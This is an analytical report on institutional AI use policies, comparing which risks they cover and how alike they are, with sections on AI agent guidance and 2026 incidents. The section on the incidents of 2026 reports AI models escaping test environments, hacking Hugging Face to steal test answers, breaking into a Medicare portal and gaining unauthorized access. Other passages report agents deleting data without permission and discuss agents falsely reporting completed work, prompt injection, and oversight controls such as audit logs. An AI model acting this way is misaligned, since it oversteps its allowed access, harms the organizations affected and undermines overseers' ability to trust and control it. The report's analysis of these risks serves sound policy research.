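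The federal documents also often discuss misuse. Hung and colleagues report 160 documents on fraud and 112 on cyberattacks and weapons, but their appendix swaps the two categories' definitions, so the counts may be reversed. This could also affect their finding that only 20% of the documents on fraud discuss finance, which would be less surprising if those documents were about cyberattacks and weapons.

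Developers' policies are mostly about misuse. All 13 sets prohibit harassment, privacy violations and criminal activity, and at least 12 have detailed rules against child sexual abuse material. More than ten also address attacks on computer security.

Some staff and student policies mention misuse, but apparently few do, and nobody has counted them. Iowa bans deceptive impersonation, Carnegie Mellon University warns about phishing, and the US Department of Energy gives guidance on deepfakes. A count based on the MIT taxonomy would have to separate fraud from plagiarism, because the taxonomy puts both in the same subdomain.

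Most institutions had rules against hacking, fraud and harassment long before ChatGPT, so they may have seen no need to repeat those rules in their AI policies.

### Autonomy

No subdomain of the MIT taxonomy exactly matches autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system takes consequential actions that nobody approved or can easily stop. The subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals" covers only systems that act against human goals or values. An assistant that misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong files might instead count as unreliable. In 2023, Snapchat's chatbot posted an image to the app's public stories by itself, which Allmendinger and colleagues classified as a lack of robustness.

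Warnings about autonomy can appear under other headings. Meta's annual filing of January 2026 mentions "errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The researchers coded this passage under robustness and security. The Maastricht team found nothing in filings for 2024 under the categories of AI's own goals, loss of human agency or multi-agent risks.

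In 2024, six of the 13 sets of developer policies explicitly covered "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", as did government policies in all three jurisdictions. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, omitted it even though China's rules on generative AI mention it and their policies matched those rules on more than 90% of the other risks. The category covers only part of autonomy risk, namely customers letting AI run something dangerous without supervision.

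The evidence on universities is both incomplete and old. None of the risks that Li and colleagues describe in American, Japanese and Chinese guidelines involves AI acting without approval. The list does include environmental risks and control of speech and thought, though Japanese universities rarely discuss either. Li and colleagues drew their categories from the guidelines themselves, none of which is later than November 2024, so the study cannot show whether universities have since written about agents, as some institutions now have.

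Policies can also limit AI autonomy without naming it as a risk, as newsrooms do when they require human oversight. Oversight works well for an article, which an editor can read before publication, but less well for an agent that sends emails or changes a database, because the harm may happen before anyone sees the result. A rule for agents would have to specify which actions need approval beforehand.

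### Deception

Staff and student policies generally treat false output as a mistake that a person should catch. The rules at the University of California, Los Angeles, Der Spiegel and the State of Iowa all rely on human checks, and none mentions that a system might mislead its user in pursuit of a goal or hide what it has done.

Invented references and false reports of completed work require different checks. A student can discover an invented reference by looking it up. If an AI agent falsely reports that it has tested a program, someone has to look at the test results or run the test again, because rereading the report will not reveal the problem.

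Even a fixed taxonomy is a poor tool for finding deception risk. In the MIT taxonomy, deliberate deception by an AI system appears only in the definitions of two broader categories, AI pursuing its own goals and dangerous capabilities, alongside weapons, persuasion and several other subjects. The Maastricht team found no disclosures in either category, so its sample probably contains no warning about deception.

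The federal documents can't settle the question in the same way. Together, the two headings cover at most 161 of the 684 documents (38 + 123), or 24%. Many of these may deal only with weapons or cyberattacks, so the share that mentions deception could be far lower.

The "deception" category in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* covers people who use AI to deceive others, for example through fraud or misrepresentation. A reader who saw only the label could wrongly conclude that developers' policies address AI systems that mislead their users.

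Meta's quarterly filing from April 2026 comes closest to an exception. It lists "employee, contractor, AI agent, or vendor error or malfeasance" among the possible causes of a data breach. Malfeasance means deliberate wrongdoing, so Meta appears to be warning that an AI agent might misbehave on purpose. But the lawyers may have just added "AI agent" to an existing list, as they did elsewhere in the same passage, without considering how the word would apply to software.

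### The omissions compared

In this table, "often" means at least one in ten of the documents, companies or sets of policies named the risk. "Rarely" means fewer did, or only individual examples are known. "Not found" means researchers looked for the risk and didn't find it, and "not tested" means they didn't look for it separately.

| Risk | Staff and student policies | Investor filings | US federal AI documents | AI developers' rules, 2023–24 |
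|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of private data | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| False output | Often | Often | Often | Not tested |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| AI taking unapproved actions | Not tested | Rarely | Not tested | Often |
| AI deceiving users or overseers | Not tested | Not found | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Not tested | Not found | Rarely | Not tested |
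| Dangerous capabilities | Not tested | Not found | Often | Not tested |
| Multi-agent risks | Not tested | Not found | Rarely | Not tested |
| Job losses or worse jobs | Not tested | Rarely | Rarely | Not found |
| Environmental harm | Rarely | Not found | Rarely | Not tested |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Not tested | Rarely, if at all | Rarely | Not tested |

The column for staff and student policies has no "Not found" entries. Claims that these policies ignore autonomy or deception may be correct, but they go beyond the evidence. A researcher could test these claims by checking a few hundred current policies against a fixed list of risks, with separate entries for autonomy and deception.

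### Is it reasonable to leave these risks out?

One defence of the omissions is that a use policy should cover only what its readers control. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) sorts 831 measures for reducing AI risk, collected from 13 frameworks, by type. Making a model follow human intentions is technical work for its developer, while deciding who may use a system, and for what purposes, is an operational matter that a university or employer can address in a policy. A student cannot control whether a model is capable of designing a weapon, so a page on the subject would only make the policy longer.

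Another defence is that other documents may already cover the risk. Hung and colleagues caution that low coverage in their results does not show that a risk is poorly governed, because their collection excludes general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it.

Many of the gaps in investor filings come from their narrower purpose. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and harm to other people counts only if it might also cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues compare two incidents from November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

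The same pattern holds across the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to company filings. Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The researchers argue that companies should also have to disclose harms to others, or that public authorities should fine companies for them. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the undisclosed harms cost the companies nothing or the companies failed to report a real cost.

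These defences are weaker when the omitted risk is AI autonomy. An employee who connects an AI agent to a work email account decides what the agent can access, whether it needs approval before sending anything, and whether to report problems. The measures that Saeri and colleagues collected include managing access, monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents, and an organization can do all three without building a model. A policy that covers only what people type into a chatbot gives employees no guidance on these choices.

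Organizations may also think less about the risks of AI that they buy. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents involving AI that they provided to others, but for only 24% of those involving AI that they only used. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies using AI may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can miss problems particular to AI, such as a supplier changing how a system behaves without telling its customers.

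Expert opinion also suggests that the risks left out of policies aren't always small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy. According to Hung and colleagues, the experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to multi-agent risks, which appear in only nine of the 684 federal documents. Hung and colleagues suggest that such risks are new, highly technical and hard to assign to anyone. That would explain why so few documents mention them, but it wouldn't justify leaving them out.

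Members of an organization can't stop a model from deceiving them, but they can verify important actions independently instead of trusting the model's own account of them. A policy could require this in one sentence. For a student who uses a chatbot to improve an essay, the existing advice to check the output is probably enough.

Employers usually decide whether AI will replace staff, and the employees who read the policy have little control over it, so leaving job losses out makes sense if the policy exists only to instruct employees. But employees may then have to look elsewhere, perhaps to a union agreement or the company's public statements, to learn what their employer intends.

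## How do the policies treat AI agents that act on their own?

Some organizations have published separate guidance on AI agents, and much of it names unapproved actions as a risk. The guidance mostly treats these actions as accidents or the result of an attack, and relies on limiting agents' access and requiring human approval to prevent them. These documents are individual examples, so they cannot fill the gap in the wider evidence about which risks policies omit.

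### Why rules for chatbots do not fit agents

The usual advice is to check AI output before using it, but an agent may act on its output before anyone can check it. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a page of advice for teachers, contrasts asking a chatbot to write an email with asking an agent to write it, send it and watch for replies.

Suppose a lecturer falls ill and asks an agent with access to her email and calendar to cancel Thursday's appointments. The agent might write to all 200 students on her course instead of the six who had booked a time. A chatbot could have drafted the same message, but she would have chosen the recipients herself. If the agent sends the message without asking her, she can only catch the mistake after it has gone out.

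An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text written by strangers. That text can contain hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them instead of the lecturer's request, even when the request is clear. This problem is known as prompt injection.

Mistakes are also more likely in a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is:

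1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Lists of approved products have a different weakness, because an employer that approved a chatbot may have let in an agent without deciding to. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory from June 2026, points out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now offer agent modes. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, from May 2026, deals with this by approving ChatGPT and Copilot but telling staff not to turn on agentic features without explicit approval.

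### What the guidance requires

Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* and the University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* advise people who use agents. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* bans staff from using OpenClaw and several related tools. OpenClaw is an agent that people can connect to their email and messaging apps. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is for federal agencies that build or run AI agents, so it covers more than a staff use policy would.

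| Organization | Risks named | Limits | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Kansas | Leaked data, mistaken actions, hijacked agents, cheating, agents that keep running in the background | Minimum access; no control of active sessions in clinical, personnel, finance or research systems | Users must watch the agent and stop it if it strays |
| University of Missouri System | Less human oversight, errors that spread, leaked data, misuse of permissions | No agentic features without approval; human review before any action | Staff, for all work they produce with AI |
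| Stanford | Leaked data, unintended actions, acting on false information, attacks | Read-only access where possible; confirmation before sending, publishing, deleting or buying | Users must check actions and disclose significant use |
| University of Vermont | Misunderstood instructions, actions outside the task, hidden instructions | Minimum access, removed after the task; approval before high-impact actions | The user, as if they had acted themselves |
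| CloudOne Digital | Software that can read files and run commands on a user's behalf | No use on company devices, and no access to company data | Staff must keep the tools away from company systems |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Autonomous decisions, irreversible actions, leaks from an agent's memory | Monitoring, with human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions | A person whom the agency makes accountable |

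Some of these rules are hard to apply. The Missouri article for staff lists "Using Agentic AI" under the heading "Prohibited or High-Risk Use", so a reader cannot tell whether the university forbids agents or only considers them risky. The Missouri page for teachers is more permissive: it tells people to consult the IT division before using agents with a university account, but lets teachers allow students to use them outside Canvas, the online system for coursework.

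Bans on a named product are clearer. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes a Wired report, describes two technology companies' responses in January 2026. Massive's chief executive warned staff about OpenClaw before any of them had installed it, under a policy of "mitigate first, investigate second". Valere's president banned it soon after an employee suggested trying it. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices.

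A ban on a specific product does not cover later products or ones the company builds itself. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), Meta confirmed in March 2026 that one of its in-house agents had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee seems to have trusted the agent and reportedly followed its advice, causing a security failure that gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information.

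### Is autonomy treated as a risk in itself?

Several universities treat autonomy as a separate risk. Kansas warns that an agent can carry out a mistake, such as deleting files or changing grades, "often before you can intervene". Stanford tells users to "limit autonomy and limit access to data", treating the two as separate problems. Vermont suggests reconsidering whether an agent is the right tool if nobody can supervise it effectively.

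Other institutions fit agents into rules they already had. The University of Central Florida has no separate AI policy and requires all AI, including agents, to follow its data governance standards. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* has a section on using agents but describes their risks in an appendix that updates its older security guidance. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance treats the concerns as matters of security and compliance. The Missouri page for teachers focuses on privacy, security and cheating, although it mentions a browser agent that reportedly began grading students' work without being asked.

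Even policies that list autonomy as a risk mostly give instructions about access. This is reasonable, because an agent without access to email can't send a mistaken message, whatever the cause of the mistake. But the lecturer's agent needs to write to her students and change her calendar, so her protection depends mainly on her approving each message before it is sent.

Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines* discuss the problems with requiring approval in more detail than the other documents. People who must approve many small actions may stop reading them, which Wharton calls "approval fatigue". Some products let the AI model decide which actions need approval. Wharton considers that insufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk.

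The guidance offers much less protection against deception by the agent itself. Kansas, Missouri, Stanford and Vermont warn about misunderstandings, false information and outside attackers, but not about an agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done. Vermont's advice to log and review an agent's activity could still expose a false report, as long as the agent does not write the log itself.

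The Australian addendum suggests recording an agent's reasoning to explain its decisions, and keeping records of its actions that people can audit. If an agent gave a misleading account of its reasoning, only the action records would reveal this.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

Vermont's rule that an agent's actions count as the user's own is simple, and it discourages people from blaming the software. Wharton makes the same assumption, based partly on US electronic transactions law. However, the provision it quotes establishes only that a contract can be valid even if a software agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person. It does not specify when an action is attributable.

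Wharton also acknowledges that users given this responsibility often cannot tell whether a product is suitable for anything beyond low-sensitivity data, and that a series of reasonable decisions could still expose university records. It therefore wants the university's systems to restrict agents, for example by granting narrow, temporary permissions and asking users to log in again before opening sensitive records. Wharton thinks agents are probably using its systems already and has no reliable way to detect them, so without these restrictions, enforcement would depend heavily on users' honesty.

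United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* sets a higher standard for the person in charge by requiring an "accountable human" with the authority and subject knowledge to review AI-supported work and exercise independent judgement. The Australian addendum requires the agency to assign accountability for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them over many steps. Both approaches are better than making whoever started the agent responsible by default, because they require the organization to choose someone.

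### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online AI platform, to steal the answers to a test. Days later, Anthropic reported that three of its Claude models had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

The best-known case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal on June 18 during an internal test in which its task was to find figures on medicine spending. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later and took about another month to notify the government. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent obtained some non-public data, but OpenAI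 found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

There is no clear case of an organization changing its staff rules because of these incidents. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the Australian addendum on June 4, two weeks before the breach, and had said in January that new requirements in the government's AI use policy would take effect in June and December. Kansas and Missouri issued their guidance before OpenAI's July announcement, and Vermont's guidance of August 31 mentions no incidents.

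Australia's later response mainly targeted AI companies. The government plans a regulator that could penalize them for breaking safety rules or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The proposal treats an AI system's departure from its developer's intentions as a safety problem in its own right. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty. OpenAI did strengthen its own security procedures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated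 safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

A staff policy at Medicare could not have prevented the breach, because the agent belonged to another organization. The agent also entered without a private account or password, so limiting the permissions of user accounts would not have stopped it. It lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so the case is a poor guide to how often an employee's agent would do the same.

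*Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a September post for local governments on the University of North Carolina's Coates' Canons blog, draws the clearest link between the incidents and advice on use policies. It cites the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, along with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity task.

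The post also gives two examples closer to ordinary office work. A Meta employee reported in February that OpenClaw had deleted hundreds of her emails without permission. In April, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's entire production database and its backups in less than nine seconds. Kansas tells users to stop an agent as soon as it makes changes they did not intend, but nobody could have reacted quickly enough to prevent the database deletion.

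The post advises local governments to decide whether agents may run on their devices and how much they may do on their own. It also recommends that IT staff approve AI tools before employees use them, and that governments ask employees whether their current tools can act on government systems. These steps are sensible, but they only work if employees report which AI tools they use. The post cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 59% of employees said they had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

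### Models as possible insider threats

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as insider risks, a term normally used for people who could misuse their legitimate access. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, though he does not consider the models malicious (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

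Nadella set out seven principles. Under them, companies should not depend on a single model for an important outcome or let a model check its own work. They should decide for themselves what a model can access, keep tamper-proof records of its actions, test whole systems continually, and run audits that do not rely on the model under review. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies should also tell the people affected when something goes wrong.

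These principles protect better against deception than the university guidance does because they do not rely on the model's own account of its work. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but says this is not enough because nobody yet knows how to make their output reliably faithful.

Missouri's article for staff recommends the same caution with agents as when giving another person access, and Wharton compares an agent running on a user's device to a malicious insider, only some of whose activity is suspicious. Nadella goes further than most of the guidance. He told an audience in Sydney in November that he wants every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026). Stanford recommends separate accounts for agents where feasible. If the lecturer's agent had its own account, the records would show whether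 she or the agent had emailed the class.

The comparison with employees is limited because the threat of dismissal may deter a careless employee but not an agent, so organizations have to rely more on technical controls. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it sells software for running and controlling agents, including Copilot Studio, which Kansas recommends. The proposal is evidence of how one influential executive thinks about the risk, but not of what Microsoft's customers tell their staff.

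### The criticism of New York's policy

The State University of New York (SUNY) approved an AI policy for its 64 campuses on April 30, 2026. Phil Hill, an education technology analyst who writes the newsletter On EdTech, argues that it governs "yesterday's AI". The policy defines AI as a system that can "formulate options for information or action". Hill thinks this definition is based on the assumption that a person will review what the AI proposes before anything happens.

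The policy also holds humans ultimately accountable for AI's work and actions. Hill objects that this means little in practice if a system makes thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews in real time. The policy does not distinguish between approving each important action beforehand and supervising a system as it runs. The Australian addendum at least names both arrangements, though it lets agencies use either. Hill adds that SUNY's purchasing rules do not equip campuses to ask suppliers what their products can do without approval.

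Hill reads the definition a little too strictly. The accountability rule expressly includes "actions made by" AI systems, so the policy covers AI that acts, even if it has no specific rules for it. The objection about accountability is stronger, because the policy makes a human responsible without specifying whom a campus should choose or what that person should check.

SUNY's campuses could still fill these gaps, since they have until the end of 2026 to write or update their own guidelines (EdTech Magazine, *What SUNY’s Systemwide AI Policy Means for Public University IT Leaders*, 2026). Hill recognizes legitimate reasons for a cautious policy, including academics' role in university governance and the need to avoid disrupting existing work. But he criticizes the policy for leaving students with different AI rules from one course to the next, and more local discretion could make that worse.

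SUNY does not appear to have answered Hill publicly. The University at Buffalo's *SUNY sets systemwide AI policy* (2026) quotes Venu Govindaraju, one of that campus's leaders, as saying that all aspects of the university need guidance on AI. Govindaraju also stresses that understanding how AI systems work is important for addressing bias, but neither comment is about agents.

### How many policies cover agents

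Hill calls the SUNY policy representative of higher education, but no independent survey appears to have counted how many AI use policies cover agents. Anyone conducting one would first have to decide what counts as coverage. Robert Morris University (2026), for example, defines agentic AI in its academic policy, whereas Central Florida's official statement mentions agents only in a list of technologies subject to its data rules. A search for the word "agentic" would count that statement and Stanford's guide equally, although only Stanford's guide would tell the lecturer to make her agent ask before emailing anyone.

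## How alike are the policies?

University AI policies name many of the same risks, and those in the United States almost always let teachers decide how students may use AI. The rules differ much more, so the same student work can be acceptable at one university and misconduct at another. It is unclear how closely the policies of companies and government agencies resemble those of universities, because no study appears to have compared all three.

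### Three kinds of likeness

Researchers who report that policies have converged may mean that the policies name the same risks, put people in the same roles in charge, or require the same conduct. Two universities could both warn about bias and leave decisions to lecturers, yet forbid different things.

Convergence means becoming more alike, which only a comparison over time can show. Most of the relevant studies describe policies at roughly one moment, so they can show that policies are alike but not that they have become more alike.

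### Shared risks and principles

The policies agree most on broad concerns. *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) examined the policies and guidance of 50 American flagship universities, the leading public university in each state. Of these universities, 49 mention bias, fairness or discrimination, but only 19 mention equity, access or accommodations for disabled students.

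*Mapping the landscape of AI governance in higher education* (Khoza, Fosso Wamba and Nyawa, 2026) covers 43 documents from 35 universities around the world. It reports a "universal consensus" on ethical values, particularly fairness, transparency and accountability, but considerable variation in how universities apply them.

The evidence for this consensus is weaker than it appears. The researchers' chart of values covers only 18 universities, and they do not report how many documents mention each value. For the University of Melbourne and a university in Galway, they inferred a commitment to accountability and transparency from general IT management documents that describe defined roles and community feedback. Almost any organization with formal governance would meet that standard. The collection also includes a 1,096-page Oxford handbook on AI governance, an academic reference work rather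 than a set of rules for students or staff.

*Comparative Analysis Of Institutional Perceptions Of Artificial Intelligence In University Education* (Byun, 2026) applied topic modelling to the public policies of 37 of the world's top 100 universities. The four main topics were academic integrity, responsible use, institutional governance and experiments in teaching. Most of the universities took a neutral, flexible position instead of prohibiting AI or actively encouraging it. Li and colleagues also found cautious acceptance in the United States, Japan and China, although the guidelines differed considerably in how specific they were.

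Byun's topics are broad enough to cover opposite rules. For example, a ban on AI in essays and permission to use it with a citation both fall under academic integrity. The topics therefore show only that leading universities discuss the same subjects, which is unsurprising.

### Who decides

LaFrance's study is the best evidence that universities divide authority in the same way. It covers about 400 documents, roughly eight per university, collected in January 2025 and updated that August.

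| Feature | Universities (of 50) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers decide how students may use AI | 50 | 100% |
| Guidance on data or approved tools | 46 | 92% |
| Sample text on AI for course syllabuses | 44 | 88% |
| Separate AI guidance from the IT department | 42 | 84% |
| Expectations for AI use in research | 33 | 66% |
| AI named in the academic integrity code | 17 | 34% |
| Students must disclose AI use | 15 | 30% |
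| Disclosure recommended but not required | 34 | 68% |

In the pattern LaFrance calls "structural convergence", teachers control AI use in the classroom, while central offices control data protection, approved tools and risk management. The counts support that description well, but the universities differ widely in other ways. LaFrance judged 32 universities to be balanced in overall tone, ten focused on innovation and eight restrictive. The 33 universities whose integrity codes do not name AI rely on older wording about unauthorized assistance.

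LaFrance coded the documents alone and does not report a test of agreement with another coder. This matters little for recording whether a university refers students to their teachers, which is usually easy to see, but it matters more for judging whether the university's tone is "balanced" or "restrictive".

The shared practice of letting teachers decide also makes the rules more varied. The University of Arkansas offers teachers sample statements that prohibit, restrict or freely allow AI. The University of Michigan's samples encourage it, allow it with disclosure or prohibit it. Two classes at either university can therefore have opposite rules.

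LaFrance suggests that the pattern reflects conditions particular to public flagships, such as state oversight, but the sample includes no private universities against which to test this. Teacher discretion, at least, is not unique to flagships, since all 101 universities that Mehreen and colleagues studied also refer students to their instructors.

Teacher discretion is less widespread in Australia. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* applied 15 invented cases of student AI use to the policies of 20 Australian universities and found that teacher discretion played a part in 204 of the 300 results, but in none of those for Deakin, Macquarie or the University of Sydney.

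### Universities and their business schools

Policies can also differ within one university. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment*, collected the AI policies of 130 American research universities in 34 states. They found only eight business schools with their own policies, all at prominent universities such as Harvard, Columbia and Michigan.

The researchers used software to turn each policy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated how similar each business school's policy was to its university's, on a scale where 1 means a complete match. The scores averaged 0.767 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.99. The researchers judged that only the business schools at Berkeley and Northwestern had policies much like their universities'.

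An average of 0.767 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The researchers do not report the average similarity across all 8,385 pairs of the 130 university policies. That figure would show whether a business school's policy is closer to its own university's policy than two unrelated universities' policies are to each other. It would also directly measure how alike American university policies are.

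Manikonda and Outlaw treat the differences as a lack of alignment. The university policies focus on data security and procurement, while the school policies deal more with teaching and particular tools. This resembles the division of work that LaFrance found, in which central offices handle data and teaching staff handle courses. Conflicting instructions in the two policies would be a problem for students, but a similarity score cannot detect them.

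The study also counted the strong words, such as "must" and "prohibited", and the weak words, such as "may" and "can", in each policy. Weak words outnumbered strong ones in 95% of the policies, which suggests that most share an advisory tone. But a simple count like this would treat the ban "students may not use AI" as weak because it contains "may".

### The same case at 20 universities

The Australian study is the best test of the rules themselves, because it holds the student's conduct constant. The table shows some of its results. "Possible breach" means a rule might apply but its scope is ambiguous, and "no clear answer" means the documents are insufficient or contradictory. No university permitted any of the 15 uses unconditionally.

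| What the student does | Permitted with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI outline and discloses it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Keeps one AI-written paragraph and discloses it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Uses AI for most of a first draft and discloses it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Finds sources with AI and checks them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Submits references that AI invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
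| Uses an AI outline despite an explicit ban | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The study measured disagreement on each case with normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) ÷ ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities in each of five categories: the four in the table and "clearly permitted". H is 0 if every university falls into the same category and 1 if they are spread evenly across all five. For the disclosed paragraph, the shares are 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, so H is 0.80. The only other case that scored as high was one where a student used AI to rewrite their language and disclosed it.

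Much of this disagreement comes from different defaults. Some universities forbid AI unless someone with authority has permitted it, while others allow certain uses if the student discloses them. Disclosing an AI-written paragraph meets a main condition at the second kind of university but may be an admission of misconduct at the first. At 14 of the 20 universities, disclosing the paragraph made no difference to the result.

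A low entropy score does not always mean that universities share a rule. Using AI to find sources scored only 0.38 because 16 universities gave no clear answer on it.

All 20 universities treat an explicit ban in the assignment as binding, but they disagree about the same outline when the instructions do not mention AI. Their agreement is therefore more about the authority of the instructions than about the conduct itself. Curtin University and RMIT University show how much a default matters. Neither mentions generative AI in its binding rules. Curtin's guidance requires written permission, while RMIT's refers students to their course requirements and does not explain what applies if those don't mention AI. Only one of the 15 cases had no clear answer at Curtin, compared with ten at RMIT.

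The individual labels are uncertain, since a second coder agreed with the original coding on only 43 of 75 results (kappa 0.395). But 26 of the 32 disagreements were between "possible breach" and "clearly prohibited", or between "no clear answer" and "permitted with conditions". Merging those pairs would raise agreement to 69 of 75, or 92%, partly because two categories are easier to agree on than five. The universities would still split 13 to 7 over the disclosed paragraph, so careless coding is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

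The 20 universities were chosen to be varied, so these figures are not estimates for Australia as a whole. They do show that real policies can lead to different results for identical work.

### What broad categories hide

Some of the similarity reported in other studies comes from their broad categories. We can estimate how much from LaFrance's figures. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen flagship universities would fall into the same category, first with broad categories and then with narrower ones.

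| Subject | Broad categories | Chance of a match | Narrower categories | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Addresses it, or does not | 96% | Requires it, recommends it, or neither | 54% |
| Data and tools | Gives guidance, or does not | 85% | Requires approved tools, recommends them, or neither | 63% |

For the narrower disclosure categories, for example, the calculation is:

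(15 × 14 + 34 × 33) ÷ (50 × 49) ≈ 54%

The universities look almost identical in whether they address disclosure, but only 54% of pairs match on whether they require it. Even that figure may be too high, because LaFrance's "recommended" group includes universities that leave the matter to the teacher, who might require disclosure or never mention it.

Privacy is another broad category. One policy might say "Do not enter confidential data into chatbots" and another "Do not enter confidential data into unapproved chatbots". Both would count as privacy rules in most codebooks, but only the second allows an employee to summarize a confidential report with the organization's own licensed chatbot. Federal agencies' rules on commercial tools differ in a similar way.

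The word "transparency" covers even more varied duties. In the documents that Khoza and colleagues read, the University of Adelaide requires research students to keep records of their AI use and describe it in their thesis. Tsinghua University may reassess the assignments of students who do not disclose AI use. In the general IT documents, transparency means little more than consulting the community.

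Policies can also differ in which products they mention. Díaz and colleagues found that 26% of the 91 policies they studied name ChatGPT. Researchers might count such a policy as a rule on generative AI, even if students cannot tell whether it also applies to Gemini or Claude.

Broad categories are still useful for identifying what institutions worry about. A university that requires disclosure and one that recommends it probably share a concern about hidden AI use, but that doesn't mean their students follow similar rules.

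### Differences outside the policies

A study can also exaggerate how much policies differ by measuring things other than policy. *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education* (Chan, 2026) scored the top 100 universities in the Times Higher Education ranking on 20 yes-or-no indicators. The weighted scores run from 0 (no adoption of AI) to 1 (full adoption).

Five American universities, led by Purdue, Texas at Austin, Illinois and Georgia Tech, scored above 0.8, while most of the 100 scored between about 0.45 and 0.65. The average was 0.63 in North America, 0.51 in Europe and 0.50 in Asia. A university's rank had almost no relationship with its score.

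Chan reasonably concludes that universities have adopted AI unevenly, but we can infer little about their rules from this. Only five of the 20 indicators concern AI policies, and they record whether a policy exists, not what it requires. Most of the others cover things like degrees, research centres, senior AI posts and student groups, so a university could score highly even if it banned AI in every exam.

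Universities with equal scores can also have different policies. The University of Sydney and UNSW Sydney both score 0.606, as do 20 other universities. In the Australian study, the University of Sydney's binding rules settled all 15 cases without relying on teacher discretion. UNSW's policies gave no clear answer in four cases, and 13 of the 15 involved teacher discretion.

Some of the index data also look doubtful. Chan records all 100 universities as offering a master's degree in AI, although the sample includes two medical institutions, the Karolinska Institute and Charité. Chan acknowledges that nobody has tested the index for validity or reliability.

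### Comparisons across sectors

The most detailed comparison outside universities is of news organizations. *Policies in Parallel* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) compared the AI guidelines of 52 of them around the world. It found that publishers had begun to converge on transparency and human supervision, but that differences between countries and organizations still mattered.

According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers measured similarity by breaking each policy into overlapping blocks of five words and counting how many blocks the policies shared. They did the same with the news organizations' general editorial guidelines as a benchmark. The benchmark is useful because any two documents from the same industry will share some standard phrases.

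Sentences can still share wording but set different rules. The two sentences about confidential data have different effects, yet they share two of their five distinct blocks, an overlap of 40%. Only about two-fifths of the documents were in English, and the researchers translated the rest by machine, so two newsrooms with the same rule in different languages could also end up with different English phrases.

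The closest thing to a cross-sector study is Kaffee and colleagues' comparison of news organizations and universities, but it covers only ten of each. Nine of the universities and five of the news organizations address sensitive data, and even that gap may be due to chance. If the 14 policies with such a rule were distributed at random between the two groups, a gap at least that wide would occur about 14% of the time.

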